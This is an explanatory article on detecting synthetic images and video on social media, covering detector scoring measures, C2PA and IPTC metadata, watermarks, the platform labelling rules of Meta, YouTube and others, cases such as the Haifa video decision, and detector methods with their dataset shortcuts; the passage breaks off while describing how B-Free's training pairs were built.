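# Detecting synthetic images and video on social media, and measuring how well platforms label them

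## What counts as synthetic and how detection is scored

Synthetic media are images, video and sound that a generative AI model has produced or altered. Some social media platforms attach an AI label to them, a notice that AI made or changed the content. To find out whether a file is synthetic, a person can read its provenance metadata, a record of the file's origin that is attached to it, or look for a watermark, a signal that the generating tool placed in the pixels or sound. If neither gives an answer, they can run a detector, a model that estimates from the content alone whether an item is synthetic. Measuring how well a platform labels synthetic media requires a defined set of posts and a rule for deciding which of them should carry the label.

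### One photograph and three questions

On the night of the US midterm elections in November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a staff writer at The Free Press, posted a photograph on X of a woman's shoes and handbag at the Michigan election party of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. The caption listed Valentino heels, a Chanel bag and other designer goods. Readers noticed a glossy sheen. *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some of them ran the image through detection tools, which flagged it as AI-generated or edited and found watermark data from an OpenAI model. Vanity Fair pointed out details on the bag and shoes that the real products lack. Reingold then wrote that she had used ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen the picture, that the woman really was wearing those items, and that "the observation holds." The A.V.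 Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* quotes her statement at length.

A model reworked a real photograph, so the picture is partly synthetic. The claim attached to it may well be true, but the posted image is poor evidence for it, because the invented details turned up in the straps and the bag, which a sceptic would examine. Whether the platform should have labelled the image depends on whose rule applies. X had no settled automatic system at the time, but a week later Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported that the company was testing one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reported that Meta announced in December that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a label on Instagram and Facebook, with an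 exemption for minimally edited images. That exemption seems to cover sharpening but not redrawing a shoe.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, although an attack on the prison did take place. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) mentions this case. It is a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content rulings, about a different video, posted on Facebook, that purported to show the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins. The Facebook video closely matched a clip that the news agency AFP had rated both false and AI-generated. Meta and the Board agreed about the video's origin, but Meta held that the post needed no AI label, and the Board overruled it because the video could mislead the public on an important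 matter at a critical time.

### Types of content

A fully synthetic image or clip is one whose entire visible content came from a generative model. The fact-checking site Lead Stories traced one example, a picture of an American airport security agent in a face-covering veil, to OpenAI's tools in *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026).

In a local edit, AI alters part of a genuine photograph or video frame. For example, a picture of the Canadian singer Tate McRae in a red "Make America Great Again" cap circulated on the same election day. The original photo showed her cap with a sportswear logo instead, so only the slogan was fake, according to Lead Stories' *Tate McRae Did NOT Post 'Make America Great Again' Photo* (2026).

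Mixed media is the broader term for any post or file that contains both genuine and synthetic material, whether side by side in the frame, one after the other, or split between picture and sound. A local edit is one form of it. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, describe a typical case in which a video reaches a newsroom after passing through several accounts, with one part of the scene captured by a camera, another part generated, and the soundtrack replaced.

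Miscaptioned material is genuine, and only the date, place or description is false. If someone reposted a real photograph of an arrest in England and said it came from France, the post would mislead people but contain no AI. A detector would be correct not to flag the photograph, and an AI label on it would be a mistake. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test collection of images that have circulated online as evidence for claims. Its reviewers accepted an image as AI-made only if they had evidence about that particular image, such as a creator's disclosure or a comparison with the original, and did not consider a debunked story sufficient.

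Researchers define the categories differently. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted posts on X into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. Their "edited" class covers digital alteration in general, including conventional Photoshop work, so the McRae cap could plausibly count as either edited or AI-generated. Yu and colleagues put AI edits and fully generated images into one positive class. Figures for "AI images" from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

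### Why the boundary is a matter of definition

Software has processed nearly every photograph on social media. A recent phone merges several exposures, reduces noise and sharpens edges, often using trained neural networks. An upscaler enlarges a small picture by estimating pixels that the camera never recorded. Background removal uses a model to identify which pixels belong to the subject, though it may leave those pixels unchanged. All three can involve AI, but few people would call an ordinary photograph synthetic because of them.

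Upscaling can be harmless, but it can also mislead. After police arrested five men near the RAF Fairford airbase in September 2026, a sharp picture of the suspects appeared on X under a satirical caption. OpenAI's verification tool showed that the company's software had edited or created the image, and Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) concluded that someone had probably made it from a blurry photograph of the real arrest. If so, a model generated the fine detail in the faces, which makes it unreliable for recognising a suspect. A watermark of this kind shows that a tool edited or created an image, but not whether it retouched a corner or generated the entire scene.

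One response is to define synthetic content by the type of operation applied. Yu and colleagues told the general-purpose AI models they tested to count generation, editing, recreation and enhancement as AI, and to disregard ordinary cropping and compression. Reingold's photograph clearly counts as AI under that rule, but its status is debatable under Meta's exemption for minimal edits.

Jia and colleagues instead define a file as synthetic, with respect to a given task, only when a generative operation somewhere in its history materially changed the property that the task evaluates. The election-night picture is therefore synthetic for anyone asking whether the bag is authentic, but perhaps not for someone asking whether a woman with a handbag attended the party. This definition also explains why the area of an edit is a bad guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues include a photograph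 that was submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared, after an editor had erased two parked vehicles from it. Most of the scene was unchanged, but the photograph was worthless as evidence. An upscaler, by contrast, may change every pixel in a landscape without altering anything that anyone would ask about. The definition is hard for a platform to apply because it does not know which question a viewer will have when it sorts uploads. It needs a fixed rule, which will misclassify some files.

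The rule for what counts as synthetic affects any statistic based on it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 40 are fully synthetic, 60 are local edits and 300 are photographs that AI software has only enhanced. Prevalence, the share of all posts in a defined population that are synthetic, is 4% if only full generation counts, 10% if local edits also count, and 40% if enhancement counts too.

### The scoring measures

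Suppose we use the middle definition, under which 100 of the 1,000 posts are synthetic and 900 are genuine. A detector scores each post from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning stronger signs of AI. These numbers are again invented.

| Detector score | Synthetic posts | Genuine posts | All posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 or above | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 20 | 36 | 56 |
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 855 | 895 |
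| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a post counts as flagged. At 0.5 the detector flags 105 posts, 60 of them synthetic and 45 genuine. The measures follow by division:

- Recall, the share of synthetic posts that the detector flags, is 60/100, or 60%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of genuine posts that it wrongly flags, is 45/900, or 5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged posts that are in fact synthetic, is 60/105, or 57%.
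- Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on synthetic posts (60%) and on genuine posts (95%), which gives 77.5%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is 91.5% here, which overstates how well the detector works. A program that classified every post as genuine would score 90% on the same posts, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves 49 flagged posts. Precision rises to 82% and the false-positive rate drops to 1%, but recall falls to 40% and balanced accuracy to 69.5%, so neither threshold is better in general.

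AUC, the area under the curve, compares detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic post scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Each of the 40 synthetic posts in the top band outranks 891 genuine posts and ties with 9, contributing 895.5 to the total. Each of the 20 in the middle band outranks 855 and ties with 36, contributing 873. Each of the 40 in the bottom band ties with 855, contributing 427.5. The total is 70,380, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUC of 0.78. A detector that ordered every pair correctly would have an AUC of 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

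Published results show why detectors need to be scored on more than one measure. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 600 AI images and 638 photographs. When the images were cropped to the relevant picture, FakeVLM had the highest recall, at 66.5%, but it also flagged 49.5% of the genuine photographs, so its balanced accuracy was only 58.5%. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught fewer AI images, 60%, but flagged just 1.6% of the photographs and had the highest balanced accuracy, at 79.2%. AUC helps to diagnose a weak result. The ten purely visual detectors in the study all had a lower AUC on this collection than their averages on eight others, by between 7 and 45 points. Their scores ranked the images less well, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the whole decline.

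Precision needs the most care because it depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. Chrysidis and colleagues measured 79% precision for GPT-5-mini on a test set that was half AI-generated. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 29% at the 10% prevalence in the table.

Recall and precision also depend on what counts as synthetic. Suppose that 15 of the 45 false flags at the 0.5 threshold fell on the 300 enhanced photographs, which the table counts as genuine. If enhancement counts as synthetic instead, the detector has caught 75 of 400 synthetic posts. Its recall drops from 60% to 19% and its precision rises from 57% to 71%, although the scores it gave the posts are the same.

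### Judging a post, screening a platform, estimating a rate

A detector's average record is only weak evidence about the single post a fact-checker has to judge. In late 2026, photographs that appeared to show President Trump kissing an aide spread on several platforms. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reported that the detector ZeroGPT rated the image "93% real" and that another tool agreed with high confidence. A watermark check then found that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. Because recall is low, such misses are routine, and an unflagged image may still be synthetic. False positives are still more damaging when the verdict will be public, because they discredit a genuine record and perhaps the person who made it. A fact-checker can leave a doubtful image unresolved, but cannot easily withdraw an accusation. Jia and colleagues likewise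 hold that a detector score may justify a closer look yet be far too weak to support a public accusation.

When a platform screens posts, the false-positive rate matters most because so much of the material is genuine. With a million posts in the proportions of the table, a threshold of 0.5 would flag 45,000 genuine posts. A threshold of 0.9 would flag only 9,000 but would miss 20,000 more synthetic ones. Which threshold is better depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. Meta's new rule limits the reach of a post detected as undisclosed AI content until the creator discloses or wins a review, so a false flag reduces an honest photographer's audience. If a flag only sends the post to a human reviewer, the platform can tolerate more false alarms, up to the capacity of its reviewers. A misinformation classifier at Meta queued the Haifa video for fact-checkers the day it was posted,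 but they never reached it because the queue was longer than they could review.

To estimate the rate of synthetic posts on a platform, a researcher needs to know how many posts are synthetic but not which ones, so errors in opposite directions cancel. At the 0.5 threshold, the detector in the table misclassifies 85 posts but flags 10.5% of the total, close to the true prevalence of 10%. At 0.9, each flag is far more likely to be correct, but the detector flags only 4.9% of posts and understates prevalence by about half. The error in the estimate therefore comes from the imbalance between misses and false flags, which a researcher can correct only after measuring both rates on similar material.

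Even a perfect detector would give the wrong rate of AI images for a platform if the sample of posts did not represent that platform. Yu and colleagues chose the ratio of AI images to photographs when they built their collection. Chrysidis and colleagues used only posts that had a Community Note, a correction written by users of X, so their share of AI images applies only to posts that someone had already found suspect.

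## How platforms decide to apply an AI label

A platform can't directly see how an uploaded image or video was made, so it relies on indirect evidence to decide whether to apply an AI label. This evidence can be metadata in the file, a watermark in the pixels or sound, the uploader's disclosure, the output of a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories), or a staff member's judgement.

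Suppose a person generates a picture with ChatGPT, saves it to a phone, crops it and posts it on Instagram. OpenAI's software may have recorded in the file that the picture was AI-generated. Instagram can use that record to label the picture only if the record survives the saving and cropping and Instagram can read the format OpenAI used. Otherwise, the label depends on the person disclosing that the picture is AI-generated, a classifier detecting it or somebody noticing.

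### Metadata from the generating tool

Two metadata formats are in common use. The more elaborate one comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. The generating tool adds a manifest to the file with statements about its origin, such as which program made the picture and that it used a generative model. The manifest also holds the company's digital signature and a hash, a short code computed from the file's data. A program that later opens the file computes the hash again and checks the signature. If both match, the statements come from the company that signed them and nobody has changed the content since. Editing software that supports the standard can add another manifest that refers back to the earlier one, so a file can carry a history of its edits.

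The simpler format is Digital Source Type, a single metadata field maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry standards body. It holds one term from a fixed vocabulary, which has separate terms for camera pictures, media created with generative AI and media edited with it. On its own the field has no signature, so a reader has to trust whoever last saved the file. According to IPTC, OpenAI and Google combine the formats by putting the Digital Source Type term inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta's generator, Meta AI, writes it into ordinary photo metadata.

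A valid manifest from an AI company is strong evidence that its tool created or edited the file, but missing metadata is hardly evidence of anything, because many genuine photographs never had Content Credentials and ordinary handling removes them from synthetic files. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it to another platform, or cropping it, was enough to remove the metadata that many services rely on. A screenshot also loses the metadata, because it is a new file that copies only the picture. Re-encoding during upload causes further losses, and *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, Billo's guide for advertisers, reports that most distribution systems still discard embedded metadata at this stage.

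Because of these losses, an image or video posted straight from the generator is much more likely to be labelled than one that has passed through several apps and accounts. Fact-checkers usually see files that have already been passed around in this way.

Even an intact record helps only if the platform reads its format. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator reported on a test in which its author posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that the outcome depended on how the author had made the file, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. IPTC worked out from the results which formats each platform seems to read:

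| Platform | Formats it seems to read | Files it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | IPTC field, not C2PA | Recognised some Meta AI images |
| LinkedIn | C2PA, not the IPTC field | Recognised all Google and OpenAI files, missed Meta's |
| Pinterest | Both, but only the simpler C2PA records | Recognised OpenAI and Meta files, missed Google's |
| YouTube | Not the IPTC field | Recognised all OpenAI files, missed Meta AI images |
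| TikTok | Not the IPTC field | Missed Meta AI images |

Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA specification, so Pinterest could read one company's records but not the other's. Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that files from Meta's generator seemed to lack Content Credentials. A Meta AI picture can therefore get an automatic label on Instagram but none on LinkedIn, even if its metadata is intact on both. IPTC recommends that generators write both IPTC metadata and Content Credentials.

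### Watermarks in the pixels or sound

An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes that the generator makes to many pixels, or to the sound wave. People do not notice the pattern, but a matching program can detect it statistically. Because the pattern is part of the content and not the metadata, it can survive a screenshot or re-encoding. Designers try to make watermarks withstand ordinary compression and resizing, but repeated processing can weaken one until the program can no longer detect it.

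The best-known system is Google's SynthID. *YouTube is now labeling AI content automatically*, a guide from the music-licensing company Uppbeat, reports that SynthID has marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. These totals don't show what share of the synthetic posts on any platform carries the mark.

A positive result is good evidence that a particular company's tool handled the file, but it does not show how much the tool changed, as with the picture of the Fairford suspects. A negative result means only that the program found no mark from the generators it covers. The picture may still come from a generator that adds no watermark, or from one whose mark the program cannot read.

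A platform also needs access to the matching program, which gives an advantage to companies that own both a generator and a platform. Google owns YouTube, and Creator Handbook's *YouTube expands automatic AI labeling system* reports that YouTube uses SynthID to find synthetic videos. YouTube's announcement uses the vaguer term "internal signals".

### Disclosure, classifiers and human review

Most large platforms ask uploaders to disclose realistic AI content. A disclosure is fairly good evidence that a clip is synthetic, since few people have a reason to describe a genuine recording that way, although a cautious creator may disclose a trivial edit. A missing disclosure is much weaker evidence that a clip is genuine, because the uploader may not know it is synthetic or may want to deceive viewers. The disclosure is also attached to the post, not the file, so it disappears when another user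 saves the clip and uploads it again. Mantzarlis concluded that platforms seemed to accept low recall on AI content from outside tools while shifting responsibility for disclosure to users.

A classifier analyzes the image or video itself, so it can be used even when no record of the file's origin survives and the uploader doesn't disclose that it is synthetic. It only estimates whether a post is synthetic, so it misses some synthetic posts and flags some genuine ones. Compression and screenshots can also obscure the traces it relies on.

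Human reviewers can use evidence from outside the file. Meta's policy staff, for example, consider news reports and fact-checks if these give a technical basis for their conclusions, such as a detection model's result or a forensic expert's opinion. A label applied this way is as reliable as the evidence behind it. A post without such a label has usually not been reviewed by a person.

### The Haifa video

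In its March 2026 decision on the video of Haifa in ruins, the Oversight Board described how Meta combined these routes. Meta automatically applied "AI Info", the ordinary one of its three labels, to still images when it found industry-standard AI markers in their metadata. Video and audio got that label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or the case reached Meta's content policy team.

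The "High Risk" label was for digitally created or altered content that posed a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter. Content edited without AI could qualify. The "High Risk AI" label had the same conditions and also required reliable signs that AI had created or altered the content. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply either label, after someone had escalated the post to them. None of the three labels reduced a post's distribution, although users who tried to reshare a labeled post might see a pop-up.

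The Haifa video appeared on 15 June 2025, two days into the war, on a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that claimed to be a news source. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) gives its length as 23 seconds. Overlaid text presented the video as live footage. The post drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters said the video was AI-generated.

None of the ways a post can get an AI label worked in this case. Meta's system could not have labelled the clip from metadata because it was a video, even if any metadata had remained after the move from TikTok, where the clip seems to have originated. The uploader did not disclose the use of AI, and the Board thought it unrealistic to expect disclosure from someone posing as a news outlet. Six users reported the post nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. A misinformation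 classifier sent the post to the fact-checkers' queue, but a verdict from them would probably have added a "false" rating and reduced the post's reach, not added an AI label.

AFP's rating of the similar clip could also have helped, because Meta extends such ratings to identical and near-identical posts. The Board suggested that the text overlay may have prevented a match. Meta had also activated its crisis protocol for the conflict, but its automated moderation kept using the existing models and thresholds. The policy team examined the video only after the Board had selected the case, and then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

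Meta said it left the video up because it did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. The Board agreed that this ruled out removal, but ordered a High Risk AI label, which does not require imminent harm. Some members thought the label was too weak unless Meta also reduced the video's reach. Meta removed the page only after the Board asked who was behind it and an investigation led the company to disable three administrators' accounts.

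The Board's findings about Meta's procedure are more informative than its findings about this one post, because the lack of automatic labelling affected every video whose uploader did not disclose the use of AI. A single badly handled post is not enough to estimate how often Meta missed synthetic videos. The Board also found several other versions of the clip, and screenshots from it, on Meta's platforms weeks later, all without labels. Its recommendations included that Meta invest in better detection tools for images, video and audio, and share data on how they perform by language and country. Outsiders could use such data to judge the system without relying on individual cases.

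### What Meta does now

Until December 2026, Meta required disclosure for realistic video and audio, but its automatic labels could appear only on still images, which did not require disclosure. A Meta help page used an image of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label.

On 2 December, Meta extended its disclosure requirement to photorealistic still images, effective immediately (EconoTimes, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, 2026). The requirement applies to content that users could reasonably mistake for an authentic recording. Cartoons and other clearly stylised material remain exempt, and the label itself does not lower a post's visibility (Sunnetci, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, 2026). Instagram and its video-editing app, Edits, have also begun to warn creators before publication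 if a file contains signals of AI use. This could remind creators who forgot to disclose, provided the signals are still in the file.

Meta has also changed its penalties for non-disclosure. In March the Board reported that Meta applied them only on escalation and after repeated failures. Now Meta can stop recommending a single undisclosed post, and can stop recommending accounts that repeatedly fail to disclose. Harrison Dupré reports that Facebook pages that post content featuring an AI-generated person will carry the label "AI-generated Page". The label describes the page as a whole and does not establish the origin of each item on it.

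All of this depends on detection. Sunnetci says the existing system combines creators' disclosures with technical signals in the files, and reports that Instagram admits automated systems cannot identify every AI-generated post. This leaves unclear how Meta would now find a video like the one of Haifa, with no disclosure and perhaps no surviving metadata.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw the AI Info label on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. On Instagram, they viewed the label over a trillion times and clicked on it or took a similar action over 60 million times, roughly once every 17,000 views. These figures show the scale of the system but not its accuracy. Calculating a labelling rate would also require the number of posts that should have been labelled, and some labelled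 posts were probably real photographs with light edits.

### YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest and X

YouTube requires creators to disclose when they use AI to generate or meaningfully alter realistic content. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives examples such as a tornado approaching a real city or a public figure confessing to a theft that never happened. Creators must also disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video. They do not have to disclose beauty filters, colour adjustment, sharpening or upscaling, because YouTube treats these minor edits as mainly aesthetic and not misleading about what happened. An upscaler that invents the details of a suspect's face uses an exempt technique, but it arguably misleads viewers.

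Since May 2026, YouTube has also labeled videos automatically if the creator does not state whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that the label for realistic content appears directly below the player on long videos and as an overlay on Shorts. For unrealistic, animated or slightly altered content, the disclosure is in the expanded description. Researchers recording labels therefore have to open the description before concluding that a video has none.

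Creators can remove most of YouTube's automatic labels, including those based only on its internal detection, by changing their answer in the upload settings. However, creators who consistently fail to disclose AI content risk a manual label, removal of the content or suspension from the programme that pays them. Labels are permanent if the content was made with YouTube's own AI tools or if staff applied them after a manual review.

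YouTube's two pages differ on files with C2PA metadata. According to the announcement, the label is permanent if the metadata indicates that a file is fully AI-generated, while the help page refers to any "content containing C2PA metadata". The difference could matter to photographers, because C2PA metadata can also document a camera picture or a small edit. Unlike Meta, YouTube does not automatically reduce a video's reach if the label is missing.

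According to Billo, TikTok combines four signals, including the labels that creators must add to realistic AI-generated content and the C2PA metadata that it has read on uploads from other tools since May 2024. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* reports that TikTok has since joined the C2PA's steering committee. Membership may improve the standard, but Meta's example shows that it does not guarantee that a company applies the standard to its own files.

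The metadata that LinkedIn and Pinterest recognise is the clearest evidence of how they decide to apply a label. Indicator quotes a LinkedIn vice president as saying in May 2024 that the company wanted everyone to be able to "accurately identify AI-generated images and video". Two years later LinkedIn recognised every OpenAI and Google file in the audit but none from Meta. A missing label on LinkedIn may mean that the picture is genuine, that its metadata was lost or that Meta's tool made it.

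Hutchinson reported in mid-November 2026 that X was still testing expanded AI labels. Some Community Notes on X identify a picture as AI-generated, but users write these notes, so researchers should count them separately from labels the platform applies.

### Labels on genuine photographs

False labels became a public issue soon after Meta introduced its "Made with AI" notice in May 2024. Photographer Peter Yan asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, why a real photograph of Mount Fuji had received one. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reported the exchange and showed a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that got the label after someone used Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop, to remove a speck of dust.

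The photographer Eric Paré makes light paintings, long exposures of moving lights, on the salt flats of Uyuni in Bolivia. Instagram also labelled these, although Paré had shared a photo of the back of the camera as proof. Paré told PetaPixel that the pictures had gone through an AI noise-reduction program (*Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go*, 2024).

Mosseri attributed the problem to Instagram following a mark in the file's metadata. TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* quotes him as saying, "People are doing benign things in Photoshop that are technically using AI." A test of another Adobe tool supports this explanation. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) found that Generative Remove, which erases objects from a photo in Adobe's Lightroom, triggered no label. Adobe explained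 that the tool was still in early access and would attach Content Credentials automatically once generally available. Removing a speck of dust had triggered a label because the tool used for it left a marker that Instagram could read, while Generative Remove could erase a whole object without leaving one.

This seems to conflict with IPTC's 2026 conclusion that Instagram does not read C2PA records. Adobe's software may also have written the simpler field, or Meta may have changed its system in the meantime.

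Meta responded by changing the notice. In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study submitted to the non-profit Partnership on AI, the company acknowledged that even minor AI edits had triggered "Made with AI" and explained that it had switched to "AI info", which could cover both creation and editing. In September 2024 it announced another change so that the notice would better reflect how much AI was used. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) said the new version penalised photographers less for using an AI feature to adjust a real photo. Neither change made the marker in the file more informative. It may record "edited with generative AI" without showing whether the edit removed dust or a person.

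The complaints returned in September 2026, when the notice read "AI Content". *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), from gen-ai.news, summarises a report in The Verge that Instagram had labelled photos edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design app Canva, while AI-generated images went unlabelled. *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reported the same two failures. The cause remained uncertain, though gen-ai.news suggested that Meta might be reading low-level metadata, reacting to traces of the processing, or using an overly broad detection model. These reports collect complaints from users, so they do not show what share of genuine photographs Instagram labels wrongly.

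The remedy depends on the cause. If the metadata truthfully records a small AI edit, such as dust removal, the fault lies in a rule that treats such edits like full generation. If an editing program writes an AI marker after an operation that generated nothing, the program's maker has to fix the program. If a classifier has mistaken a photograph for a synthetic image, the platform has to improve the classifier or raise its threshold. A photographer who still has the exact file they uploaded can narrow down the causes by reading its metadata. An AI marker suggests one of the first two causes, and its absence makes a classifier error more likely.

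Such errors have more serious consequences under the December rules. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right". Hutchinson (2026) warns in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the wider enforcement could produce more false positives.

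## Detecting synthetic still images

When an image has lost its metadata and has no readable watermark, the picture itself is the only evidence left in the file. A detector turns the picture into a score or a verdict. Researchers build most detectors by training a model to separate genuine photographs from synthetic images. Detectors differ mainly in which properties of the picture the model uses, and those properties largely determine which images it misses.

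### Traces in pixels and frequencies

Many generators first compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it to full size, a step called upsampling. A fixed rule computes each new pixel from its neighbours, which leaves regular relationships between adjacent pixels that a camera does not produce. The NPR ("neighbouring pixel relationships") detector measures these relationships and passes the result to a classifier.

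Other detectors first apply a Fourier transform or a similar operation, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. A texture that repeats every few pixels may be invisible in the picture but produces distinct peaks in the transform. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fake or JPEG?* that this approach gave near-perfect accuracy on images from generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of generator. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, reproduce the frequencies of photographs more closely. The traces they leave also vary more between models, so a detector trained on one generator often fails on images from another.

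Pixel traces can still be strong in new images. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on about 6,100 receipts, posters, tables and similar images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, along with nearly 6,000 real ones. One detector, NPR, caught 81% of the synthetic images, while the other four caught between 8% and 17%. After the researchers saved the images as JPEGs at quality 65 out of 100, NPR caught almost none of the synthetic ones in any of the six categories, because JPEG compression discards the fine detail that NPR depends on.

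### Reconstruction by a generator

A second family of methods uses a generator to reconstruct the image being tested. The best-known example, DIRE, adds noise to the image, has a diffusion model remove it, and compares the result with the original. A diffusion model should reproduce an image it could have generated more closely than a photograph, so a small difference suggests a synthetic image. DIRE then trains a classifier on the map of differences. A related method, DRCT, uses reconstructed photographs as difficult training examples.

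An image from a very different generator may leave as large a difference as a photograph does. DIRE scored almost perfectly on its creators' test set, but Grommelt and colleagues note that its performance dropped sharply on a larger, more varied one. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, measured its average balanced accuracy across ten sets of images at 54%, close to chance.

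### Features from a pretrained vision model

A third approach starts from a large vision model already trained on many millions of images, such as CLIP or DINOv2. The model converts a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it. The detector UnivFD leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only one final layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training this layer takes little compute, and in early tests the detector worked well on images from generators that were absent from the training data.

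Embeddings are a weak basis for detection because they mostly describe what a picture shows. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and generated cats. Its accuracy dropped sharply because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs. Their own detector relies less on the picture's subject. It divides the picture into small patches and compares their statistics with those of genuine photographs.

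Retraining the whole vision model also helps. On the same test images, Guillaro and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 68.5% when they trained only the last layer on top of DINOv2, and 95.2% when they adjusted every layer. They suggest that the last layer mostly holds information about content, while the generator's traces appear in earlier layers. Another detector, RINE, takes its features from intermediate layers for the same reason.

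*RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer variant, adds a small, specially computed change to each image and measures how far its embedding moves. On average, the embeddings of synthetic images move further than those of photographs. The researchers trained the detector on images from a single older generator and report a 7.8% average improvement over existing detectors on a range of other generators. They attribute the difference in movement to generators partly memorising their training images, and derive a lower bound on this difference that rises with the degree of memorisation.

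### How a file format can inflate a score

All of these methods can go wrong if the genuine and synthetic training images differ in some irrelevant way. In GenImage, a widely used collection with more than a million images of each kind, the photographs were JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, while the generated images were PNGs, which lose no detail. A model could therefore tell them apart by detecting traces of JPEG compression.

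Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors treat JPEG compression as a sign that an image is real. When they compressed generated test images, even at quality 95, the detectors began to classify many of them as real. Compression might have caused this by destroying the generator's traces, so they repeated the test on uncompressed real photographs, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney images classified 80% of these photographs as real before compression, 95% after compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60. The detector had evidently learned to associate JPEG compression with real images.

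Image size was a similar shortcut for detectors. Each generator in GenImage produced square images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide depending on the generator, while the photographs varied in size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on.

The researchers then trained new detectors on photographs and generated images of similar size and equal JPEG quality. Average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83% for one type of network and from 74% to 86% for another, with less than a quarter of the original training data. The shortcut had reduced accuracy on images that didn't share it, but it had also inflated some scores. Without it, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size.

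Treating JPEG compression as a sign of authenticity is especially harmful on social media. Platforms often compress uploads again, so a detector that relies on this shortcut would pass nearly every synthetic image there. Some researchers now correct for the problem. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) compressed all of GenImage's generated images at quality 96 before testing on them. Scores on the uncorrected version of GenImage are hard to interpret.

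Newer collections still have this problem. In the GPT-Image-2 test, all the generated files were PNGs and some of the real ones were JPEGs, so part of NPR's 81% recall may come from the format. Another result also suggests that NPR can pick up the wrong signal. On a collection that stores both classes without compression, Guillaro and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.6% for NPR on images from DALL·E 3. A score that far below 50% means that NPR separated the real and synthetic images almost perfectly but labelled them the wrong way round.

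### Training on aligned pairs

The obvious remedy is to make the genuine and synthetic training images as alike as possible, so that only the generator's traces distinguish them. Guillaro and colleagues did this for their detector, B-Free, in four steps:

1. They took 51,517 photographs from a public collection.
2. They ran each one through Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting tool, which normally replaces a marked area. With no area marked, the tool regenerated the whole picture with the same content.
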